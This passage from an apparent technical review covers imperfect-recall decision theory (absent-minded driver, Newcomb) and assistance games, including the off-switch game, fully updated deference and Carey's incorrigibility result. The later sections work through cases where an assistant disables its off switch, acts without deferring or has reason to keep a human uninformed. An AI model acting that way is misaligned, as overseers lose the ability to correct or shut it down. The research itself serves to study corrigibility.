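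Suppose a plan reaches history h with positive probability P(h), and some other way of continuing from h is worth g more, given the agent's belief at h. The agent remembers h, so it can switch to that continuation at h and leave the rest of its plan unchanged. The environment responds only to actions, so the switch doesn't affect what happens before h or in runs that never reach h. The plan's value therefore rises by P(h) × g, so the original plan wasn't optimal.

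In the three-step tiger problem without discounting, for example, a plan that listens three times is worth −3. The agent's first two sounds both come from the left with probability 0.3725, and opening the right door is then worth 6.68, while listening again is worth −1. Changing the plan to open the right door in this case adds 0.3725 × 7.68 = 2.86. Opening the left door after two sounds on the right adds another 2.86, which brings the plan to the optimal value of 2.72.

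The argument fails if the agent can't remember h, or if the environment responds to the policy itself as well as to the actions.

### Forgetting what chance revealed

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land. It can stop and collect a reward of 1, or go on to a desk where it must name the side that came up, which it has forgotten by then. The reward at the desk is 3 for correctly naming heads, 4 for correctly naming tails and 0 for a wrong answer. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and always name tails at the desk, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

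But when the coin lands heads, the agent would rather go on and name heads, to get 3 instead of 1. It can't plan this for heads alone, because at the desk it gives the same answer whichever side came up. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example with this structure and concludes that a complete model has to specify whether the agent can use what it knows now to influence what it does after forgetting.

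Forgetting one's own actions does less harm. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a plan is ex ante optimal exactly when the agent would never want to revise it, provided the agent loses no information about chance events and never faces the same decision twice in a run. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) uses a closely related condition, A-loss recall, under which the best plan can also be computed in polynomial time.

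The agent must still be able to revise its whole remaining plan, not just one action. In the two-step example from the last section, changing either action alone does not improve on "B, then A", but changing both to get "A, then B" does.

An agent may also forget on purpose if using memory or computation lowers its utility. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) show that for agents who lose utility by computing, under natural assumptions, the plan that is best in advance is again the best on reconsideration.

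### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and gives a reward of 0, the second gives 4, and driving past both leads to a motel and gives 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

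In the terms of the last section, the driver is a memoryless agent with one observation and no clock. A policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing at any intersection. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The two deterministic policies are worth 0 and 1. Tossing one coin at the bar to choose between them gives a value between 0 and 1, so the driver has to randomise separately at each intersection to get more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with a 1957 proof that this kind of randomising can help only an agent that may face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it.

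Suppose first that the driver can't randomise, so the plan is to continue. The driver will pass both intersections and, on arriving at one, gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting then seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. Yet the driver's preferences haven't changed, and they have learned nothing new, since they always knew they would reach an intersection. If the driver then reasons that they would also have exited earlier, they must be at the first intersection, where continuing is better, and the reasoning starts over.

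The puzzle remains when the driver can randomise. Under the optimal policy, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3. A natural belief is therefore that this is the first with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver holds this belief fixed, they can look for the best p to use from here on. At the first intersection, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p². At the second, it is p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The weighted average is highest at p = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the planned p = 2/3.

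Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only policy that this kind of review leaves unchanged, but its value in advance is only about 1.19. In the review, the driver applies the new p to the present and future intersections but assumes the old p for the past, even though both intersections would in fact follow the same policy. The driver can remove this inconsistency by treating the present choice either as separate from every other choice or as the same choice wherever it occurs.

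### Four ideas from decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause, holding the agent's choices at other times fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, including that it acts the same way wherever it faces the same situation.

The agent also needs a rule for forming beliefs about where it is. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible location by the expected number of times the agent is there. The version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) used here weights each run by its probability, given that the agent's situation occurs at least once in the run. It then divides that weight equally among the places in the run where the situation occurs.

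In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the standard illustration, a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and remembers no earlier waking. The probability of heads on waking is 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. At p = 2/3, the driver's probability of being at the first intersection is 0.6 under SIA. Under SSA it is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3, because runs that exit at once contain only the first intersection and the others contain both.

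### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) connects CDT and SIA to updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent should follow the policy that was best in advance. Her setting is a POMDP in which runs must have finite expected length. The agent has no memory or clock and receives a utility when the run ends.

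Let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under a policy π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in s once and following π at every other step. The theorem states that if π is ex ante optimal and sometimes plays a after observation o, then a maximises

Σ F(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. Dividing by the total number of visits turns the weights F(s) into SIA probabilities, so this is the test that an agent using CDT and SIA would apply.

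For the proof, suppose another action b has a higher sum than a. Change π so that, after o, it shifts a small probability ε from a to b. Each visit to a state that produces o is one opportunity for the change to matter, so the value of the policy changes by

ε Σ F(s) [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

plus terms of order ε² for runs in which the change matters more than once. For small enough ε the first term dominates, so the new policy is better and π wasn't optimal.

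At an intersection under p = 2/3, the driver's two actions compare as follows.

| | If this is the first (probability 0.6) | If this is the second (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. The 1.6 is higher than the plan's value of 4/3 because SIA counts every run once for each intersection the driver reaches. Runs that end at home or at the motel count twice, while those that end at the first exit, with a payoff of 0, count once.

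Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of the theorem in 1997 and checked it on the driver, but they were unsure what it settled. They describe commitment to the best plan as obviously the right rule of behaviour, but their proof assumes that a driver who deviates at one intersection will still follow the old policy at the other. They find that assumption appealing but don't think it is always valid. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict, so there is no paradox.

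### Why passing the test isn't enough

If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never exiting, the best policy is never to exit. A driver whose policy is always to exit is certainly at the first intersection, where exiting gives a payoff of 1. Continuing once would lead to the second intersection, where the policy would exit for a payoff of 0. Always exiting therefore passes the CDT and SIA test, even though its payoff is half that of the best policy.

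The value of continuing with probability p is now 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4. That policy also passes the test, because the expected gain from continuing at the second intersection exactly offsets the expected loss at the first, leaving the driver indifferent. The best policy, the worst policy and one in between therefore all pass.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states that a policy passes exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. At such a policy, no small shift in the action probabilities raises the value at a rate proportional to the shift's size. Gradient methods can search for these policies, whereas finding the ex ante optimum is NP-hard even with a single observation.

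*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that first-order reasoning can also badly misjudge large changes. In the original driver problem at p = 2/3, the causal calculation values both actions at 1.6, so it gives every alternative the same value, including exiting with certainty. But a driver who always exited would get 0.

### Oesterheld's argument for evidential decision theory

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives a parallel argument for EDT with SSA. Suppose the agent follows π and observes o. Under EDT, considering an action a, which may be randomised, means considering the policy that plays a whenever the observation is o and otherwise follows π.

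If o occurs n times in a run, SSA gives each of those n places a probability of

P(run) / (n × P(o)),

where P(o) is the probability that o occurs at least once. The expected utility of a is the sum, over all such places, of this probability times the utility of the run. Each run contributes n equal terms, so the n cancels. P(o) is the same for every a, because the agent's response to o can't affect whether o occurs a first time. What remains is the sum of P(run) × U(run) over runs that contain o. The choice of a has no effect on runs that don't contain o, so EDT ranks the actions exactly as the agent would have ranked them in advance, with its responses to other observations held fixed.

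Every run of the driver problem contains an intersection, so the expected utility under EDT is 4p − 3p², and the driver chooses p = 2/3. With the payoffs 1, 0 and 2, EDT also picks the right policy, because a driver who considers continuing expects to continue at both intersections.

EDT can still go wrong when there are several observations. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses left, centre or right without knowing whether this is its first or second choice. If it goes right, it then chooses X or Y without remembering which route it took. The reward is 5 for "left, right, X", 1 for "right, Y" and 0 for everything else. The policy "right, Y" passes the EDT test, because going right is best if the agent plays Y, and Y is best if the agent always goes right. But the best policy tosses a coin between left and right and then plays X, which gives an expected reward of 5/4.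 Getting from "right, Y" to this policy requires changing the responses to both observations at once.

"Centre, X" is worth 0. It passes the CDT test because a single departure from centre can never produce "left, right", but it fails the EDT test because an EDT agent considers tossing the coin both times. Every ex ante optimal policy passes the EDT test, and every policy that passes the EDT test passes the CDT test. If no observation can occur twice in a run, the same policies pass both tests.

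### Objections

The pairing of beliefs with decision theories matters. Each pairing leads to a single policy in the original driver problem.

| Decision theory and beliefs | Probability of continuing | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.528 | 1.275 |

A wrong pairing also leaves the agent open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one although they lose money overall. Piccione and Rubinstein describe such a bet for a problem with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, the sleeper can accept a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Under CDT with SSA, the sleeper values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. After tails the sleeper accepts twice, so the expected result is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.45.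 The sleeper refuses the bet under EDT with SSA, which includes both losses in the calculation, and under CDT with SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3.

Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, criticizes one of the good pairings by constructing a Dutch book against agents that use CDT with the 1/3 answer to Sleeping Beauty. He attributes the problem to CDT letting the values of impossible outcomes influence a decision. A rough example is the driver who always exits, who is put off by the outcome "continue, then exit", which no deterministic policy can produce.

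The difficulty for EDT is deciding which other choices count as the same choice. Vincent Conitzer found a Dutch book that exploits this difficulty, and Oesterheld acknowledges that his own result fails in such cases. Suppose a coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, with equal probability. The sleeper wakes once in a red room if it lands heads, once in a blue room if it lands tails, and once in each room if it lands on its edge. At each waking the sleeper chooses left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, or right, which pays 2 if it landed on its edge. Before the toss, always choosing left has an expected payoff of 2, and always choosing right has an expected payoff of 4/3.

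In the red room, SSA gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each, so left is worth 1.5. The rooms are symmetrical, so a sleeper who chooses right should expect to do the same in the blue room. That makes right worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the sleeper chooses the worse policy. Oesterheld's proof avoids this by assuming that a choice in one room is no evidence about the choice in the other.

Another commenter objected that dividing each run's probability among its locations and then adding the parts back together achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that it has no mathematical purpose and said its only role is to produce a version of EDT with beliefs about location. He also thinks consistent preferences over entire policies require the view from before the run.

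### Environments that react to the policy

So far the environment has responded only to the agent's actions. Commenters on *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* contrast this with facing another player, who may work out the agent's strategy and respond to that. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

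A POMDP whose hidden state is "full" with a fixed probability f, and "empty" otherwise, fails to model this problem because the probability depends on the policy. Agents who take both boxes find the opaque box empty. In the POMDP, taking one box is worth 1,000,000f and taking both is worth 1,000,000f + 1,000, so taking both is better for every f.

Changing the transition function doesn't let it represent a predictor that fills the box with probability q, where q is the agent's own probability of taking one box. When two agents both take one box, the agent with q = 1 always finds the money, while the agent with q = 0.5 finds it half the time. Both start in the same state and take the same action, so T(s, a, s′) would need two different values. The proof that beliefs form an MDP also fails, because it requires the same prior for every policy.

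*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in environments like this one, agents that learn the value of each action can converge only to a policy whose actions are optimal given that the agent follows it. If the agent takes one box with probability q, taking one box earns $1,000,000q on average and taking both earns $1,000 more. The agent therefore learns a higher value for taking both, whatever q is, although taking one is the better policy.

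Adding a variable repairs the model. The state can record the whole policy, chosen in an imaginary first step, as in the designer's approach to limited memory. Alternatively, the model can include the prediction as an earlier event in which the agent itself acts.

### The predictor's simulation as a possible location

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is in the simulation or in reality. Newcomb's problem then has the same form as the driver's. The agent faces the same decision twice, first in the simulation, where its action determines whether the box is full, and then in reality. SIA gives each location a probability of 1/2. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 in the simulation and loses $1,000 in reality, so CDT favours it by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

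Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. In one of their examples, a predictor that is right 75% of the time can be modelled as simulating the agent half the time and otherwise filling the box at random. SIA now gives the simulation a probability of 1/3, and CDT still favours one box. The belief rule matters here too. If the transparent box held $400,000, taking one box would be worth $750,000 in advance and taking both would be worth $650,000. CDT with SIA gives the same ranking. SSA gives the simulation a probability of only 1/4, so under CDT with SSA, taking one box has an expected loss of 0.75 × 400,000 − 0.25 × 1,000,000 = $50,000 relative to taking both.

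Cooper and colleagues' general model adds dependence functions to the usual states, actions and transitions. A dependence function maps the agent's policy to the action probabilities of some part of the environment, such as a predictor or a similar agent. The transition function then takes those actions as input. The form of the dependence functions determines how much of the earlier theory still holds.

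If a dependence function describes what someone would do after watching a fixed number of independent simulations of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy passes the CDT and SIA test. These functions are exactly the polynomials in the action probabilities that can be written with non-negative coefficients.

For example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if, for each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA Dorothea has a 6/7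 probability of being a simulation. Her best policy, p ≈ 0.88, passes the test and is worth about 2.19. Always defecting (worth 2.08) and her worst policy, p ≈ 0.36 (worth 1.68), also pass.

Other dependence functions have no exact simulation model. If they are continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate them, and the optimal policies of these models approach those of the original problem. If they are differentiable, Cooper and colleagues construct beliefs without simulations. They choose the weight on each location and the effect the agent expects to have there so that the two together match the result of a small change in its policy. The ex ante optimal policy again passes the causal test, as does any other policy that no small shift improves to first order.

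The approach can fail altogether when the dependence is discontinuous. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if the agent is certain to take one box, treating a probability of 0.999 like 0. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce this rule, because an agent with q = 0.999 always has some chance of taking one box in all of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problem with a discontinuous dependence function, the only ex ante optimal policy fails the causal test under every reasonable set of beliefs about location. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, expects to influence that copy's action, and gives no probability to situations that never arise. Their positive results also require actions at different times to be independent given the policies, and they show that this assumption can't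 be dropped either.

In all these results, the "ex ante optimal" policy is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it. This is an evidential standard, and a causal reasoner might not accept it. For example, if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent that used CDT to choose a plan at any later time would still plan to take both boxes.

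## A human and an assistant with different information

People who work with an AI assistant adjust what they do to how they expect it to respond. The assistant, in turn, has to work out from their behaviour what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as an assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human knows the reward function and an assistant has to infer it. The game consists of:

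- a world state x, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
- transition probabilities T(x, u, a, x′), where u is the human's action and a is the assistant's;
- a reward parameter θ, which never changes and which only the human sees;
- a reward R(x, u, a; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior over x and θ, and a discount factor γ.

In each round, both players act at the same time and then see each other's actions. The assistant receives the human's reward, so it wants the human to have coffee rather than wanting coffee for itself.

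### Two players, one POMDP

If the human followed a fixed rule, the assistant would face an ordinary POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state. But a human who wants to be understood chooses actions based on how the assistant will interpret them, so the two policies must be worked out together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players, like the designer who chose whole decision rules for a forgetful agent. The coordinator sees only what both players see, which excludes θ.

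The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is a pair (x, θ), where x is a world state in S and θ is a reward parameter in Θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. An action is a pair (δ, a), where δ is a rule that assigns the human an act for each possible θ, and a is the assistant's act. The observation is the human's act and the new world state.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. One of the coordinator's actions is "the human adds bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup, and the robot adds bread".

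Suppose the assistant's belief about θ is b, the rule is δ, and the human does u. The new belief is

b′(θ) = b(θ) / P(u) if δ(θ) = u, and 0 otherwise,

where P(u) is the total probability of all parameters for which δ prescribes u. The transition probabilities cancel because they don't depend on θ. In the kitchen, seeing the human add bread under the rule above proves that they want a sandwich. If the rule were "add meat in either case", seeing meat would prove nothing.

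The human's policy doesn't drop out of this update, as the agent's policy does in an ordinary POMDP. The human's choices depend on θ, so the assistant can interpret them only if it knows the rule behind them. That is why the rule has to be part of the coordinator's action. The Bellman equation is

V(x, b) = max over (δ, a) of Σ b(θ) [ R(x, δ(θ), a; θ) + γ Σ T(x, δ(θ), a, x′) V(x′, b′) ],

with the outer sum over θ and the inner one over x′.

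The reduction preserves the optimal value. After any shared history, the human's policy is a map from θ to actions, which is a rule δ, so the coordinator can imitate any pair of policies. Conversely, both players see the same history, so each can carry out their part of any deterministic plan the coordinator chooses. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies uses only θ, the world state and the assistant's belief about θ.

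The drawback is the number of rules. With 5 human actions and 10 reward parameters, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules, and if the assistant also has 5 actions, the coordinator has 48,828,125 actions to consider at every step. The problem is still much easier than the general problem of a team whose members have different information, which is NEXP-complete and so provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. In the general problem, the coordinator's hidden state has to include everything each member has privately observed, whereas here the only private information is θ.

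### Why the human should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that doing what would be optimal when working alone can be a poor way to inform an assistant. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

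Suppose θ = 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. An assistant that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5. Its best estimate is the average, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the assistant concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human loses 0.02 at first but increases the total by about 4. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

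### What the reduction asks of the human

The coordinator's solution is the best the human and the assistant can do if they agree on a complete plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players this way is clearly infeasible. The difficulty is greatest when there are several optimal plans. For example, a red card could mean tea and a blue card coffee, or the other way round. Either convention works perfectly if both players use it, but if they use different ones, the human gets the wrong drink every time.

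The solution also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues remove this assumption and most of the computing cost with one change to the Bellman update. When the algorithm works backwards from the last step, it already knows which plan the assistant will follow after each human action. For a given act a, it can therefore calculate the value of each action to a human with parameter θ,

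Q(x, θ, u) = Σ T(x, u, a, x′) αᵤ(x′, θ),

where αᵤ is the alpha vector of the plan the assistant follows after u. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q, so, for a reward that depends only on x and θ, the new alpha vector is

α(x, θ) = R(x, θ) + γ maxᵤ Q(x, θ, u).

The update no longer requires a search over rules because the instruction for one θ affects the value only at that θ. For each world state and plan, the algorithm can choose the ten instructions separately, so it evaluates 10 × 5 = 50 actions instead of 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The number of assistant plans still grows as in any other POMDP.

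To allow for mistakes, they replace the maximum with an average over what the human might do. Commonly, the probability of u is proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means a more rational human. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β = 2, the human picks the better one 88% of the time. The assistant has to know these probabilities. The human's Q-values also depend on the assistant's future responses, so this model still describes a person who understands how the assistant will react.

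### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made the problem an ordinary POMDP again by fixing a model of the human and training an assistant to respond to it. In their version of Minecraft, the human wants to build a particular house and the assistant can't see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with more than 20,000 possible actions. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

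Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced assistants that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an assistant that doesn't yet know the goal is usually penalised for building. Even their best version built only 7% of the house. They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that it might then learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

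AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts from the history which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A tree search then uses these predictions to plan, so the predicted goal replaces an exact belief.

The human model matters too. Human models that only maximised reward built far faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues used that model as the partner when comparing AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, the way developers train many language-model assistants.

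| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. If a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they hope to replace, because they found it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

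### Learning a convention by playing

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coordination problem. The human and the assistant play T rounds. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both see the reward. With 10 values of θ and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of deterministic policies.

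Their algorithms run in polynomial time and eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If the best pair averages 0.9 a round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 a round. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this target grows roughly like T^(3/4), or like √T if the players start with a shared code. Making the average shortfall per round ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it.

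The method treats an assistant's policy as a list of pairs, each made up of a human action and the response to it. For any θ, the human uses the best pair on the list. Adding a pair never makes the policy worse, and it helps less if the list already contains good pairs. This property, called submodularity, lets fast algorithms reach 63% of the optimum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

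The human computes a joint plan, follows their half of it and rarely changes the plan. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each action works best. If the two share a code, the human can announce a new plan through a sequence of actions. The guarantee therefore applies only if the human also runs an algorithm. It also assumes that preferences in later rounds don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, and that the assistant has no private information.

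### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the four researchers who introduced assistance games, uses one to study shutdown. An assistant is considering an act but doesn't know its value to the human. It can go ahead (for instance by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or defer to the human, who either allows the act or switches the assistant off.

Suppose the act is worth 6 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value it has. Acting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers, the human allows the act only when it is worth 6, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on average. In general, if X is the value of the act, deferring to an informed and rational human is worth E[max(X, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[X] and 0.

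The assistant defers because it expects to learn something, just as the tiger agent listens before opening a door. It has less reason to defer when it expects to learn less.

| Probability that the act is good | Acting | Deferring | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 0.08 | 1.3% |

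At 0.99, deferring gains only 0.08. If asking takes up human time worth 0.1, the assistant does better to act without asking. In the last column, the human is assumed to make the wrong choice at the same rate for good and bad acts. A human who is wrong 2% of the time is worth consulting at 0.9 but not at 0.99.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first sends a signal about their preferences. The assistant never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the assistant leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

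### Fully updated deference

This dependence on uncertainty led to a well-known objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads. The objection is that an assistant that is unsure what people want can do better than obey them indefinitely. It can observe them, learn what they want, and then act on that. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. In the example above, three independent signs in favour of the act, each 85% reliable, raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.996, and the gain from deferring falls to 0.03.

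If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, this does little harm, because the human would almost never have stopped it. It is dangerous when the assistant is confident and wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI, supposedly built to satisfy human preferences, that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because this AI is uncertain only about the colour, it has a reason to let people correct its choice of colour, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

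Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant whose learning leads to the right answer should eventually stop deferring, because by then it does what people want. On this view, the objection applies only to learning procedures that lead to the wrong answer. Critics agree, but they want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write a procedure that is sure to lead to the right one. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely designers are to get the prior and the set of possible reward functions right.

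### Errors in the assistant's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that ordinary programming errors can remove an agent's incentive to obey. His scenarios are POMDPs in which a human supervises the agent and the parameterised reward function contains a mistake.

The same effect can occur in the off-switch game. Suppose the true probabilities are as before, but the programmers wrote 2 where they should have written −8. The assistant now believes that the act is worth either 6 or 2, so it is sure that allowing the act is right. If it also expects the human to choose wrongly 10% of the time, it values deferring at 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 and acting at 4.4, so it disables the switch. In fact, acting is worth 0.4 and deferring is worth 2.92. Watching the human won't correct the error, because the prior assigns zero probability to the true value.

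A wider prior helps, but the designers have to know which possibilities to include. If the assistant gives −8 a probability of 0.1 and 2 a probability of 0.3, it values deferring at 3.70 and acting at 3.40, so it defers.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces this work, quotes Carey's argument that a shutdown button is meant for cases where all other assurances have failed. Nobody would need one if the prior and the reward function had no bugs. Carey recommends seeking systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. He also describes difficulties with the simple ways of building such a system.

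### When each side sees something different

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, the human and the assistant each observe part of the state, and both want the same outcome.

In one example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete the human's files. The code is written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant sees which version the code is for, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

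| The computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and defers only when the code is for 2.0. Running the 1.0 code gains 3 or loses 1, which adds (3 − 1)/4 = 2/4 to the expected payoff. When the assistant asks, the human allows the code only on version 2.0, which adds 5/4. The total is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. So even with a rational human and a shared goal, the best assistant sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to switch it off.

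Part of the reason is that a human who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is for 2.0. If the assistant could say which code it had, it could always defer, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer, at no loss, to a human who knows everything it knows. An assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. They also show that informing the human better can make the assistant defer less, even though this moves the situation closer to the first case.

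In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is type A or B.

| The computer runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always defer. The human then allows the code only on 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole version number, always deferring is worth 7/6, but the assistant can do better by running type A without asking and deferring on type B. Type A contributes (1 − 2 + 3)/6 = 1/3. On type B, the human refuses only on version 1.0, so type B contributes 1, for a total of 4/3. The extra information makes it possible to avoid the worst outcome without blocking any others, but only if the assistant asks less often.

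Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, allowing a single additional message changes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. However, more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff.

That guarantee fails for a human who doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. Such a human can get a lower payoff after learning more, which may give the assistant a reason to keep them uninformed.

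These assistants bypass the switch because doing so raises the human's payoff, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. Their examples are small and last one round, with no penalty for seeking feedback. They don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

### Rewarding deference directly

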